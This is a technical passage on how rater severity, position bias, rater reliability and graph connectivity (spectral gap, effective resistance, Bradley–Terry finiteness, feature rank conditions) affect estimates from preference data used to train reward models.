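The bound implies that, as a dataset grows, the variance approaches σ²/dᵢ if λ2 × hᵢ grows without limit. This can happen even if λ2 shrinks towards zero, as long as the neighbours' degrees grow faster than λ2 shrinks. The estimate becomes exact only if the node's own degree, dᵢ, also grows without limit.

This condition can't hold for raters in the full graph if each response has a fixed number of ratings, say three. A rater's neighbours in that graph are responses, so hᵢ stays at 3 however many responses the rater scores. Jochmans and Weidner therefore apply the theorem to the projected graph, which contains only raters. Each rater's neighbours there are other raters, whose degrees can grow.

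Some comparisons don't depend on λ2 at all. Jochmans and Weidner (2019), in *Supplement to “Fixed-Effect Regressions on Network Data”*, also bound the variance of a difference between two effects. If exactly the same raters scored both responses, once each, the bound becomes an equality:

variance = σ² × (1/dᵢ + 1/dⱼ)

If the same three raters scored both responses, the estimated difference in quality has variance 2σ²/3, even if the rest of the dataset is barely connected. Global connectivity matters when different raters scored the two responses.

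### High λ2 with poor estimates, and the reverse

The supplement contains two examples that show how far λ2 and precision can diverge. The first is a star, in which one central node is linked to every other node and there are no other links. A project has this shape when a single rater scores every response once. Its λ2 is 1 at any size, which is very high. The estimate of the rater's severity becomes more precise as responses accumulate. Despite the strong connectivity, the estimate for each response has a variance of about σ² however large the project becomes, because each response has only one rating.

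The second example is a hypercube, which generalizes the square and the cube to N dimensions. It has 2^N nodes with N links each. Half the nodes can stand for raters and half for responses, with no links inside either half. As the graph grows, λ2 = 2/N falls towards zero, while hᵢ = N. Their product is always 2, so it doesn't meet the condition that it should grow. The bound still limits the variance to about 1.5 times σ²/N, so every estimate approaches its true value as N increases.

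Even that limit is pessimistic. With N = 10, there are 512 raters and 512 responses with ten ratings each, and λ2 is 0.2. The true variance, calculated from all the eigenvalues, is 0.114σ². This is 14% above σ²/10, compared with the 50% allowed by the bound, and this excess vanishes as N grows. The condition on λ2 × hᵢ is therefore sufficient for good estimates but not necessary.

λ2 can even fall when a graph improves. Start with a star and join the outer nodes in a ring, so that the graph looks like a wheel with spokes. The new links lower the effective resistance between the outer nodes, and they can't raise it anywhere. But λ2 drops from 1 to about 1/3 in a large wheel, partly because the outer nodes now have more links among themselves relative to their links to the centre. A planner who tried only to maximize λ2 would reject these helpful links.

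Effective resistance avoids these problems. *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama, 2019) compares it with the spectral gap for data in which people choose between items and each linked pair is compared many times. On a star of n items, an earlier error bound based on the spectral gap grows as √n, while the paper's resistance bound does not grow. On a barbell, which consists of two fully connected groups joined by a long line, the spectral bound grows as n^3.5 and the resistance bound as √n. The paper also proves that no method can do much better than the resistance bound in general. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) still uses a spectral bound, which depends on the second-smallest eigenvalue of the unnormalized Laplacian.

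Resistance is also practical to calculate. Finding the resistance between two nodes requires solving one set of linear equations in the Laplacian, and Hendrickx and colleagues point to solvers whose running time is nearly proportional to the number of links. Calculating it for every pair would be slow in a large dataset, but a developer usually needs only a few comparisons, such as those between languages or vendors.

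### Two networks from economics

Jochmans and Weidner measured these quantities in two real datasets. In the North Carolina schools data, students link the teachers who taught them, much as responses link the raters who scored them. In data from the British Household Panel Survey, workers who change occupation link the occupations. Both graphs are projected, with only teachers or only occupations as nodes.

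| | Teachers | Occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes in the largest component | 11,945 | 365 |
| Linked pairs of nodes | 41,612 | 14,825 |
| Median degree | 11 | 67 |
| Median hᵢ | 5.5 | 46 |
| λ2 | 0.0039 | 0.3289 |
| True variance ÷ usual approximation (σ²/dᵢ), on average | about 2.5 | 1.034 |
| Trace measure (average variance of the effects ÷ σ²) | 0.3545 | 0.0577 |

The textbook approximation is nearly exact for occupations, but for teachers its standard errors are about 40% too small on average. Even at the lowest decile, the true variance is 1.29 times the approximation. An analyst who relied on the approximation would therefore be far too confident about which teachers are best.

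The upper bound is tight for occupations and much looser for teachers. At the median hᵢ, it limits the true variance to about 1.07 times the approximation for occupations but only to 48 times for teachers. The low λ2 of the teacher graph correctly indicated that the approximation might fail, but the actual ratio was 2.5, far below the bound. Computing that ratio required the full matrix.

The trace measure in the last row shows how much noise inflates the variance of the estimated effects. For teachers, the variance will be too high by about 0.35σ² on average, and the same would happen to raters in a similar graph. A project could therefore find a wide spread of estimated severities that consists largely of noise. The usual approximation puts the excess for teachers at 0.18σ², so correcting with it would remove only about half of the error.

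The teacher graph has a bottleneck because few teachers change schools. Teachers in the same school share many students, but comparisons between schools depend on the few teachers who moved. Jochmans and Weidner warn that collecting more years of data won't automatically improve those comparisons. The occupational graph has far fewer nodes and many more moves between them, including promotions within a firm. Jochmans and Weidner add that some of these moves may be false, since people describe their own jobs inconsistently. Preference data could have the same flaw if, for example, two people shared one rater account. The false links would raise λ2 without making the comparisons more trustworthy.

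Cheng, Ho and Schorfheide (2025), in *Optimal Estimation of Two-Way Effects under Limited Mobility*, found an even more weakly connected teacher graph in newer North Carolina data. It covers 5,332 teachers and 41,243 students over two years, and λ2 is about 0.00017. They also used simulations to isolate the effect of mobility. In the baseline, 5% of teachers changed schools between the two periods. The true variance of the teacher effects was 0.06, but the least-squares estimates had a variance of 0.18. When 12% of teachers changed schools, λ2 rose from about 0.0005 to 0.02 and the variance of the estimates fell to 0.088. The variance due to noise therefore fell from 0.12 to 0.028, with the same number of test scores. Shrinkage can also reduce this noise, but it introduces some bias.

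Weak connections also distorted the estimated correlation between the two sets of effects. In the baseline simulation, better teachers tended to have stronger students, with a true correlation of 0.15, but the least squares estimate was −0.23. Each score determines the sum of a student effect and a teacher effect quite well, so an error that raises a teacher's estimate tends to lower the estimates of that teacher's students. In preference data, if noise made a group of raters look too lenient, the model would underestimate the quality of the responses they rated. A developer might then conclude that lenient raters had received the worst responses, even though leniency had played no part in the assignment.

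### Comparing values of λ2

The values for teachers and occupations are on a different scale from the λ2 of a full rater–response graph. The worked example has a λ2 of 0.29 as a full graph. Projecting it onto its two raters with Jochmans and Weidner's method gives a λ2 of 2, the maximum. He and Robin's normalization divides the projected matrix by the raters' original degrees, which include ratings of unshared responses, and gives 0.5 for the same four ratings. A threshold such as "λ2 should exceed 0.1" is meaningless unless the graph and normalization are specified.

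A conversion exists when every response has the same number of ratings, k, all from different raters. It follows from a formula by MacKay and colleagues that relates the eigenvalues of the full graph to those of a projected matrix:

λ2 (full graph) = 1 − √(1 − λ2 (projected graph) × (k − 1)/k)

If every student in the first North Carolina dataset had exactly two teachers, the projected value of 0.0039 would correspond to about 0.001 in the full graph.

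MacKay and colleagues calculated λ2 on the full-graph scale for three small panels. In the first, every pair of assessors had an object in common, and λ2 was about 0.42. In the second, the links between assessors were sparser, and λ2 was about 0.18. The third panel was disconnected, so λ2 was 0.

They use these values to answer a question that the variance formulas leave open, which is how far the estimates could move if some scores were wrong. Let δ be the change in each score and Δᵢ the resulting change in each estimated effect. When all scores have equal weight, their robustness bound is

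√(Σ dᵢ Δᵢ²) ≤ (1/√λ2) × √(Σ δ²)

The factor 1/√λ2 is about 1.5 for the first panel and 2.3 for the second, and the third panel has no finite bound. The bound requires a normalization that keeps a weighted average of the qualities and severities fixed when scores change. If the analyst instead sets the degree-weighted average of the rater effects to zero, the bound is larger by a factor of √2.

The bound implies that the estimate for a single response changes by at most √(Σ δ²) / √(dᵢ λ2). If one score is wrong by 1 point in a graph with λ2 of 0.18, the estimate for a response with three ratings can move by at most about 1.4 points. This holds whether the error is random or deliberate, because the bound makes no assumption about noise. But the bound allows for the worst possible pattern of errors, so it soon becomes too loose to be useful as errors accumulate. If 100 scores were each wrong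 by 1 point, the limit would be about 14 points, which is more than the full range of a five-point scale.

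## What changes when raters compare two responses?

When a rater chooses between two responses, the rater's severity drops out. Suppose the rater's impression of each response is its quality effect q plus a rater effect b. The difference between the two impressions is

(q₁ + b) − (q₂ + b) = q₁ − q₂

In the worked example, the separate scores from S and L put Q ahead of P, but either rater would have preferred P in a direct comparison, apart from noise. A rater's severity can't be estimated from these choices, because changing b doesn't affect them.

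*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* derives the Bradley–Terry model from the difference between a rater's totals for two responses. It assumes that each rater adds a personal bias to the value of each response and picks the higher total. Any bias shared by both responses cancels. If the remaining difference in bias follows a standard logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley–Terry formula. The derivation also assumes that these differences are independent across comparisons. A rater with a lasting habit, such as favouring the first response, violates that assumption.

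### Average scores from the same raters

Severity also cancels in scores if the same raters scored both responses. Least squares estimates a response effect as the response's average score minus the average effect of its raters. When two responses have the same raters, once each, the second average is the same for both, which leaves

estimated difference = average score of i − average score of j

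The two-way model and the raw averages then agree exactly, so correcting for rater severity cannot change which response wins. The rest of the graph helps only to estimate the rater effects, which this comparison doesn't use, so λ2 does not appear in the variance that Jochmans and Weidner give for this case.

Rater effects cancel only partly when the two responses share only some of their raters. Suppose each response has three ratings, two of them from shared raters. If the effects of the two unshared raters differ by 2 points, as those of S and L do, the difference between the raw averages is off by two-thirds of a point. The two-way model removes this bias but adds some variance. With 100 ratings per rater and a λ2 of 0.01, the variance of the estimated difference is at most 0.89σ² under the general bound in Jochmans and Weidner's supplement. The limit is 1.33σ² with no shared raters and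 0.67σ² with three. Giving both responses to the same raters is therefore an easy way to protect against a badly connected graph, if the developer only needs to compare those two responses.

### Position bias

A choice can still depend on which response the rater saw first. A simple model adds a position effect c to the log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of an outcome:

log-odds of choosing the first response = r_first − r_second + c

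This is the Bradley–Terry model with a "home-field advantage", which *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) describes for sports teams. Here, the home team is the response in the first position.

Position effects can be large when the raters are language models. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) showed them each pair of responses in both orders. They chose whichever response came first in 15.0% of comparisons and whichever came second in 4.2%, so about a fifth of the comparisons produced no consistent preference for either response. The direction of the bias varies. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), three models favoured the second response, and one of them chose it more than 60% of the time.

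The size of the effect also differs between raters. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that the first response won the majority of GPT-4o-mini's repeated judgments on 21 of 29 questions, compared with 17 of 29 for GPT-4.1-mini. Only GPT-4o-mini's result differed significantly from an even split. This suggests giving each rater a separate c, but a single value per rater may still be too simple. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), the same model chose the first text 11% of the time in one run of a test and 49% in another run of the same test that day.

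The evidence on people is more mixed. In *Automated Concept Discovery*, humans chose the second response almost exactly half the time, though raters with opposite biases could also produce an even split. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) studied a 2009 change at Stack Exchange, which began showing answers with equal scores in random order instead of by age. An older answer had been up to 30% more likely to be chosen when it was always listed first. The preference for the first answer grew with the number of answers on the page, so it may be weaker when there are only two.

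The usual remedy is to randomize the order. Each response then has the same chance of benefiting from its position, so a constant c favours neither response on average. But randomization makes the better response's lead look smaller, as the table shows for two responses whose true reward gap is 1.

| Position effect c | Better response wins when first | Better response wins when second | Average | Gap implied by the average |
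|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 69% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 95% | 27% | 61% | 0.45 |
| 4 | 99% | 5% | 52% | 0.08 |

The better response still wins more often than not in every row, so the ranking stays the same. However, a rater who strongly favors one position looks like one who can hardly tell the responses apart. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* points out that a rater who always takes the first text gives each side a score of exactly 0.5. Randomization balances the effect only over many comparisons, so any single choice may still be due to position.

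Showing each pair in both orders works better when the rater gives a numerical preference. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) splits such a score into two parts. Let s(A, B) be the score in favour of the first reply when A comes first:

content part = ½[s(A, B) − s(B, A)]

order part = ½[s(A, B) + s(B, A)]

Under the log-odds model above, the content part equals the reward gap and the order part equals c. For the paper's trained evaluator, the order part was on average 1.5 times as large as the content part, and in 75.8% of pairs the evaluator favoured the first reply in both orders. It had seemed 94.9% accurate in a test that always put the preferred reply first. *Who can we trust?* (2026) likewise makes language models' preference probabilities symmetric before fitting a Bradley–Terry model.

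A developer can also estimate c, the rater's bias toward the first response, and subtract it. Hunter shows that the rewards and c are uniquely determined if the comparisons connect all the items and contain a loop in which each item appears first against the next. Adding up the log-odds around such a loop cancels every reward and leaves only copies of c. The shortest loop is a single pair shown in both orders. If a dataset shows each pair only once, a developer can still detect the bias if the order was random. An unbiased rater should then choose the first response about half the time, so 70 first choices out of 100 would be strong evidence of bias. Both methods require a record of the order, which *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) kept for every trial in its study of text and audio responses.

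### One component for every prompt

When raters choose between two responses, the data form a comparison graph. Only responses are nodes, and a link joins any two that a rater compared directly. Each link is labeled with the rater. As in the rater–response graph, a chain of links makes two responses comparable, and separate components have no common scale.

Raters usually compare only responses to the same prompt, so the comparison graph has at least one component per prompt. The comparisons then determine each response's reward only up to a constant for its prompt, as the first section described for Bradley–Terry training. A dataset with 10,000 prompts and one pair of responses for each has 20,000 responses in 10,000 components. Connecting them all would take at least 9,999 comparisons between responses to different prompts.

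Having a rater choose between two responses instead of scoring them removes the rater's severity, but it also removes the link that the rater's scores provide between prompts. Suppose one rater scores both responses to each of 50 prompts. If the rater's severity is constant, it cancels from the difference between any two of the 100 scores, so all 4,950 pairs are comparable. If the same rater instead makes one choice per prompt, only the 50 pairs that share a prompt are comparable.

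Rankings of whole language models avoid the problem because each node is a model, which can answer any number of prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* cites a chatbot arena with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 per model. In reward modeling, N responses typically have only N/2 comparisons, one for each pair. The paper concludes that estimating a separate reward for every response is impractical, and that a reward model has to predict rewards from features of the text. The next section covers whether this can also make up for the missing links between prompts.

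### When the estimates are finite

A connected graph guarantees a least-squares estimate from scores, but not a finite Bradley–Terry estimate from choices. The standard method is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. If one rater prefers A to B and nobody else compares them, the probability of that choice is σ(r_A − r_B), which keeps rising as the gap between the rewards grows, so no finite gap maximizes it.

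Hunter gives the exact condition, which Ford published in 1957, for the estimate to be finite. However the items are divided into two groups, some member of each group must beat some member of the other at least once. If one group won every comparison between the groups, raising all its rewards together would always make the data more probable. Equivalently, if an arrow is drawn from the winner to the loser of each comparison, there must be a path along the arrows from every item to every other.

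Perfectly consistent data therefore never satisfy Ford's condition. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, the ranking is obvious but the estimated gaps are infinite. If C beats A instead, the results form a cycle, and the estimated rewards are finite and equal. The Bradley–Terry model estimates the size of a gap from how often the weaker item wins, so it needs some upsets to give finite estimates.

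Upsets may not occur even when several raters compare each pair. With a true gap of 1, three raters choosing independently all pick the same response 41% of the time, and five do so 21% of the time. Hunter's example extends the model to car races from the 2002 NASCAR season. Four of the 87 drivers finished last in every race they entered, and Hunter had to remove them before fitting the model.

A penalty on large rewards, or a prior distribution for them, makes every estimate finite. When raters unanimously choose A over B, the data still show which response they prefer, but whether the estimated gap is 2 or 4 depends largely on how strong a penalty or prior the analyst chose.

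### How many comparisons are enough?

Suppose a project compares each possible pair of n items with probability p, independently of the others. An item then has about np comparisons, and the chance that it has none is roughly e^(−np). The expected number of isolated items is therefore about n × e^(−np), which falls to 1 when p = ln(n)/n. This value is also the threshold for connectivity, so the graph is almost certainly disconnected when p is well below it and almost certainly connected when p is well above it.

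Han, Xu and Chen (2020), in *A General Pairwise Comparison Model for Extremely Sparse Networks*, proved that the largest error in the estimated rewards of n items tends to zero as n grows, under two conditions. The probability p of comparing any two items must be at least of the order of (log n)³/n, and the true rewards must stay within a fixed range. For 10,000 items, the condition on p corresponds to about 780 comparisons per item if its unspecified constant is 1. The connectivity threshold corresponds to about 9 per item, or 46,000 in total. A dataset of isolated pairs has one comparison per item, far below both.

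Random pairing is not the cheapest way to connect a graph. A chain connects 10,000 items with 9,999 comparisons, but its ends are then very poorly comparable. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, offer a result for any fixed design. With high probability, and for all pairs at once, the error in an estimated reward gap is at most a constant times

√(Rᵢⱼ × log n) + (log n)² / λ2(L)

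Rᵢⱼ is the effective resistance between items i and j when each comparison is treated as a unit resistor. λ2(L) is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the ordinary Laplacian. This Laplacian is not corrected for degree, so the values of λ2(L) are not comparable with those of λ2 in the previous section. The theorem requires the true rewards to lie within a fixed range and λ2(L) to grow faster than (log n)².

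The resistance term corresponds to the variance formula for scores. If no pair is compared more than once and λ2(L) is large, Rᵢⱼ is close to 1/dᵢ + 1/dⱼ, so it depends mostly on how many comparisons each item has. The extra term arises because the Bradley–Terry estimate is not a linear function of the data, so errors elsewhere in the graph can affect the estimated gap between two items. Suppose two items are each compared L times with each of n − 2 others, and there are no other comparisons. The resistance between the two is 2/((n − 2)L), which shrinks as n grows, but the extra term is (log n)²/L, which doesn't shrink unless L increases.

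This result covers designs that are much less regular than those in earlier theory. It doesn't require the many repeated comparisons on every link that Hendrickx and colleagues assumed for their resistance bound, and it allows some items to have far more comparisons than others. When each pair has its own probability of being compared, the result holds if the smallest probability is well above (log n)²/n.

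The condition is still demanding for preference data. λ2(L) is at most n/(n − 1) times the smallest degree. For 10,000 items, (log n)² is about 85, so even the least-compared item would need well over 85 comparisons if the asymptotic condition were taken literally. When every prompt forms its own component, λ2(L) is zero and the theorem doesn't apply to the dataset as a whole. A developer could apply the theory to each prompt separately, but with only two or four responses per prompt, measuring the gaps between them precisely requires many choices for each pair.

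The number of comparisons needed to estimate the quality gap between two responses depends on how evenly matched they are. In large samples, a comparison that the first response wins with probability p acts as a resistor of 1/(p(1 − p)) ohms, and the resistance of the circuit between the two responses is the variance of their estimated gap. If the responses are evenly matched, each comparison has a resistance of 4 ohms, so 100 comparisons estimate the gap with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the true gap is 3, each comparison has a resistance of about 22 ohms, and the same precision takes more than 550 comparisons. One-sided comparisons therefore quickly show which response is better, but it takes many of them to measure the gap precisely.

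### Raters who differ in reliability

Some raters notice small differences in quality and others choose almost at random. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, give each rater k a parameter γₖ that multiplies the reward gap:

P(k prefers i to j) = σ(γₖ(rᵢ − rⱼ))

Unlike severity, γₖ does not cancel when a rater compares two responses. When γₖ is near zero, the rater's choices are close to coin flips, and when it is large, even a small gap in quality makes the choice nearly certain.

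Ignoring differences in how careful raters are can reverse a ranking. Suppose responses A, B and C to one prompt have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. A careless rater with γ = 0.25 compares A with C, and a careful rater with γ = 1 compares B with C. Multiplying each reward difference by the rater's γ gives log-odds of 0.5 for A over C and 1 for B over C. A plain Bradley–Terry model, which leaves out γ, would rank B above A even if each comparison were repeated without limit.

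Xu and colleagues warn that more data can increase such a model's confidence in wrong estimates. In their simulations, the plain model's 95% confidence intervals contained the true scores less often as comparisons accumulated. But every simulated rater was equally likely to judge any given pair. Under that design, the better item wins more often on average, so with enough data the plain model still ranks the items correctly and misestimates only the gaps between their scores. The ranking is more likely to be wrong when careless and careful raters judge different pairs.

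To see what identifies γ, consider data without noise, in which the log-odds of every rater for every pair are known. Taking logarithms of their absolute values gives

log |log-odds| = log γₖ + log |rᵢ − rⱼ|

This is the two-way model again, with a pair of responses in place of a single response. If each prompt has only one pair, two raters' reliabilities can be compared only if a chain of shared pairs connects them. Without one, log-odds of 2 could mean a gap of 2 and an average rater, or a gap of 1 and a very sensitive rater. If the careful rater in the example above also compared A with C, the log-odds would be 2, compared with 0.5 for the careless rater. That would show that the careful rater's γ is four times as large, and A would rank ahead again.

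Prompts with three or more responses can add more links, because the quality gap between responses A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. A pair of equally good responses adds none, because every rater picks each response half the time.

Xu and colleagues prove that the scores and reliabilities are identified up to a shift of all the scores and a common scale. They fix the shift by requiring the scores to sum to zero, and the scale by requiring the logarithms of the reliabilities to sum to zero. They also require every reliability γ to be positive, because otherwise reversing the ranking and assuming that every rater favors the worse response would fit the data equally well. The theorem also requires at least two scores to differ, and it assumes a design in which every rater has a positive chance of comparing every pair. This assumption is realistic for a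 few language models acting as raters, but not for hundreds of people who each see a small sample of prompts.

*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2026) models inattention instead of low sensitivity. The rater makes a Bradley–Terry choice with probability q and otherwise flips a coin. The two models differ most on easy pairs. If the true gap is 5, a rater with γ = 0.5 chooses correctly 92% of the time, while a rater with q = 0.5 does so only 75% of the time and can't do better on any gap, because half of that rater's choices are coin flips.

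Either parameter takes many comparisons to estimate. Suppose a rater has q = 0.7 and sees only pairs with a known gap of 1. They choose the better response 66% of the time, while a perfectly attentive rater would do so 73% of the time and a rater choosing at random 50%. These rates are so close that after 20 comparisons the standard error of q is about 0.46, almost half its possible range. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 420 comparisons. In practice the gaps are also unknown, which makes estimation harder.

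Aczel and colleagues stabilize the estimates with a prior distribution for q. Their algorithm repeatedly updates each rater's value as

q = (expected number of attentive choices + α − 1) / (number of comparisons + α + β − 2)

where α and β describe the prior. With α = 8 and β = 4, the prior peaks at 0.7 and has the weight of ten comparisons. Suppose a rater then judges five pairs, each with a known gap of 1. If all five choices favour the better response, the estimate settles at 0.73, and if all five favour the worse one, it settles at 0.62. The prior prevents wild estimates, but it also means that the model treats nearly all raters with few comparisons alike.

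Xu and colleagues note that γ measures a rater's sensitivity to the ranking the model has learned, not objective correctness, so even a precisely estimated low value may reflect unusual taste. It may also reflect a habit of favoring one position. When the order is random, a rater who always picks the first response is indistinguishable from one who flips a coin, and the model will give their choices almost no weight. If the habit is milder, recording the order and estimating c would recover information that a low reliability score alone would lose.

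## Can a reward model's shared parameters replace missing links?

They can, provided that the features of the text vary enough within each rater's batch and that the reward model describes quality correctly. The two-way model gives every response its own free effect, so it can compare two raters only through a chain of shared responses. A reward model instead calculates quality from the text, using the same parameters for every response:

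score = f(prompt, response) + rater effect + noise

What we learn about f from one rater's scores also applies to the responses that other raters scored. This can connect raters who scored no responses in common.

### A rank condition on features

The simplest case is a linear f, in which the developer trains only the reward model's final linear layer. The numbers that enter this layer are the features, and f is a weighted sum of them. The design matrix now has a column for each feature and each rater, and none for individual responses. The data identify all the weights and rater effects if

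rank = features + raters

The count leaves out any constant feature, because the rater columns already add up to a column of ones.

The condition fails exactly when some weighted sum of the features is constant within every rater's batch. The rater effects could then offset a change in the weights, leaving every predicted score the same. Estimating the weights therefore depends on how much the features vary among the responses that the same person scored. A project with 1,000 raters and 4,000 features needs at least 5,000 ratings, and a rater who gives only one rating contributes nothing to the estimated weights.

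Connectivity is a special case of this condition. Suppose each response has its own feature, equal to 1 for that response and 0 for all others. The model then reduces to the two-way model, and the rank condition holds (after dropping one redundant column) only if the graph is connected. A large network that can fit each response separately comes close to this case. Training still produces an answer but, as with ridge regression, the split between rater bias and response quality then depends on the penalties and the training procedure.

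Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, prove a similar rank condition for the choices of a single decision maker. Their example has four alternatives, two features and only two comparisons, which share no alternative:

| Comparison | Features of the first | Features of the second | Log-odds for the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | w₁ + w₂ |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | w₁ − w₂ |

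If the log-odds are 3 and 1, the weights must be 2 and 1, and these weights also give the gap between alternatives from different comparisons. Li and Xu write that "connectivity alone is no longer decisive". In preference data, though, a feature that describes only the prompt has the same value for both responses, so its weight cancels out of the comparison, as any constant for a prompt does.

The advantage disappears if the model also gives each alternative a free score for whatever the features miss. Li and Xu cover this case too, constraining the free scores to sum to zero and be uncorrelated with the features. Their rank condition then requires a connected graph. *Deep Ranking with Heterogeneous Effects* (2026) combines free scores with a flexible function of the covariates and also needs constraints to separate the two.

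### Coding and medical answers

Suppose rater A scores only coding answers and rater B scores only medical ones. A correct coding answer deserves a 4, a correct medical answer deserves a 3, and an error lowers either score by 2 points. Rater A's effect is 0 and rater B's is −1.

| Rater | Topic | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | coding | no | 4 |
| A | coding | yes | 2 |
| B | medical | no | 2 |
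| B | medical | yes | 0 |

Both raters took off 2 points for an error. But B's correct answer scored 2 points lower than A's, and the table can't show why. B could be 2 points stricter than A, or the raters could be equally strict and medical answers could be worth 2 points less. The column for "medical" is identical to the column for B, so the rank is only 3 for four unknowns. An ordinary reward model has no rater columns, so it would attribute the whole difference to the topic.

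Now suppose A scores a correct medical answer that B never sees, and B scores a correct coding answer that A never sees. Both responses get a 3. Each rater has now scored medical answers 1 point below coding answers, so the remaining point of the gap between the raters must be B's severity. The raters still share no response, so the rater–response graph still has two components. Either new rating would have been enough, but with both we can check that the topic affects both raters equally.

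With noise, the precision depends on how much the topics overlap. If topic is the only feature, least squares gives

variance of the severity difference = σ² × [1/n_A + 1/n_B + (x̄_A − x̄_B)² / W]

where n is a rater's number of ratings and x̄ is the share of them that are medical. W measures how much the topic varies within batches. It is the sum, over all ratings, of the squared difference between the topic (0 or 1) and that rater's average. If each rater scores 100 responses and 5% of them come from the other rater's main topic, the variance is 0.105σ². If both see an equal mix, it is 0.020σ². With σ equal to 1 point, the standard deviations are 0.32 and 0.14 points.

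Neither λ2 nor the number of shared responses appears in this formula. W includes every rater in the project, so a third rater who scores both topics would make A and B comparable even if A and B each scored only their own topic.

### Quality that the features miss

This depends on f being right. Suppose B's responses came from a weaker language model and are a point worse than A's in some way that the features don't record. B's scores all fall by a point, so B's estimated effect becomes −2 instead of −1. Correcting for B's supposed severity then adds 2 points to every score B gave, which hides the difference in quality. In general, a rater's estimated effect includes the average quality that the features missed in that rater's batch. Collecting more ratings under the same assignment makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this error.

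A few shared responses would expose the mistake, since B would score them only 1 point lower than A does on average. Random assignment also helps, because the missed quality then has about the same average in every large batch. The missed quality still adds noise that shared responses would avoid, so σ² in the formula above has to include its variance.

### Collinearity with the raters

The nearest formal result comes from Jochmans and Weidner, who add covariates to the two-way model. Their measure ρ is the share of a covariate's variation that the rater and response effects cannot explain. It runs from 0 to 1, and near 0 the covariate is almost indistinguishable from those effects. With several covariates, the relevant ρ is that of the combination with the least remaining variation. The paper defines ρ using the largest eigenvalue of the relevant matrix, but the proof requires the smallest,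 and the two agree only when there is one covariate.

Their Theorem 3 limits how much the variance of an effect can rise because the covariates' coefficients are unknown:

increase in var(α̂ᵢ) ≤ (2σ²/ρ) × [(1 − ρ)/(dᵢ λ2 hᵢ) + qᵢ/m]

Here m is the number of ratings, and qᵢ measures how far the average covariates of node i are from zero, relative to their usual size. The second term is usually negligible in a large dataset. Suppose a response has three ratings, λ2 × hᵢ is 10, and the covariate is the response's position in each rater's queue. If ρ is 0.5, the first term limits the increase to 0.07σ², which is small compared with the basic variance of σ²/3. If ρ is 0.05, the limit is 1.27σ², almost four times the basic variance.

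This theorem can't justify doing without links, because it requires a connected graph. It also keeps a free effect for each response, and these effects absorb every feature of the text, including its length, so ρ is 0 and the bound is infinite.

The idea behind ρ is still useful without response effects. A developer can calculate the share of each feature's variation that remains within raters. In the coding and medical example, this share is 0.19 when 5% of each batch comes from the other topic, which makes the variance of the severity difference about 5.3 times (1/0.19) what it would be with an equal mix.

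### When the prompt reveals the rater

This share is very small in some datasets. In PRISM, participants wrote their own prompts, so a prompt may contain clues to its author's language, interests and style. If some combination of features predicts the rater perfectly, f can absorb that rater's severity. Adding an explicit rater effect doesn't help, because the scores don't determine how to divide the severity between f and the rater effect.

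The result is an offset between prompts. If a strict rater wrote short, informal prompts about programming, the reward model may give lower rewards to all replies to such prompts, even when new users write the prompts. Giving each rater a random selection of other people's prompts breaks the association between prompt style and rater severity, though a network with enough capacity could still memorize each prompt along with its rater's severity.

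If each user keeps to one topic, their choices also can't show whether they are careless or the responses are hard to tell apart. *Users as Annotators* (2025) gives an example in which two sets of parameters describe the same user. In one, the user is fully attentive and the preference probability is 0.6. In the other, the preference probability is 1 but the user is attentive only 20% of the time. If inattentive users choose at random, both predict the same choice 60% of the time, since 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. For users with different backgrounds and fixed topics, the paper gives everyone in a known group the same preference probability. Differences within the group then reflect attentiveness, but only if its members really do share that probability.

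### What Bradley–Terry training recovers

Reward models trained on choices usually have no rater terms. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* by Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar analyzes such training, starting from the probability, in the data, that one response beats another on a given prompt. With unlimited data, Bradley–Terry training finds the rewards whose predicted probabilities are closest to these true probabilities. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over pairs and weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. If the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, the learned rewards therefore depend partly on which pairs the developer chose to compare.

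Pukdee and colleagues show that the model is exactly right when, for each prompt, the chosen and rejected responses come from two independent sources. They warn that it may be wrong when someone writes the chosen response by editing the rejected one. In a simulation, they added cyclic preferences that no set of rewards can represent. As the data grew from 128 to 131,072 comparisons, the learned rewards approached the predicted compromise, and their typical error fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points. When the model was right, that error was 2.8 points at the largest data size.

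The training target is therefore a blend of the preferences of the raters who judged each pair. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) describes a result by Dumoulin and colleagues that shows why a blend can mislead. They compared one rater who likes both short and long responses, but not medium-length ones, with two raters, one who likes short responses and one who likes long ones. Training on the single rater's preferences gave a very different model from training on the two raters' preferences.

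### Connectivity between responses

Pukdee and colleagues also define a connectivity measure for reward models with shared parameters. Take any two reward functions, f and g, that the model could represent. The measure, λ_conn, is the smallest possible value of

(average squared disagreement about reward gaps in the training pairs) / (average variance of f − g among test responses to the same prompt)

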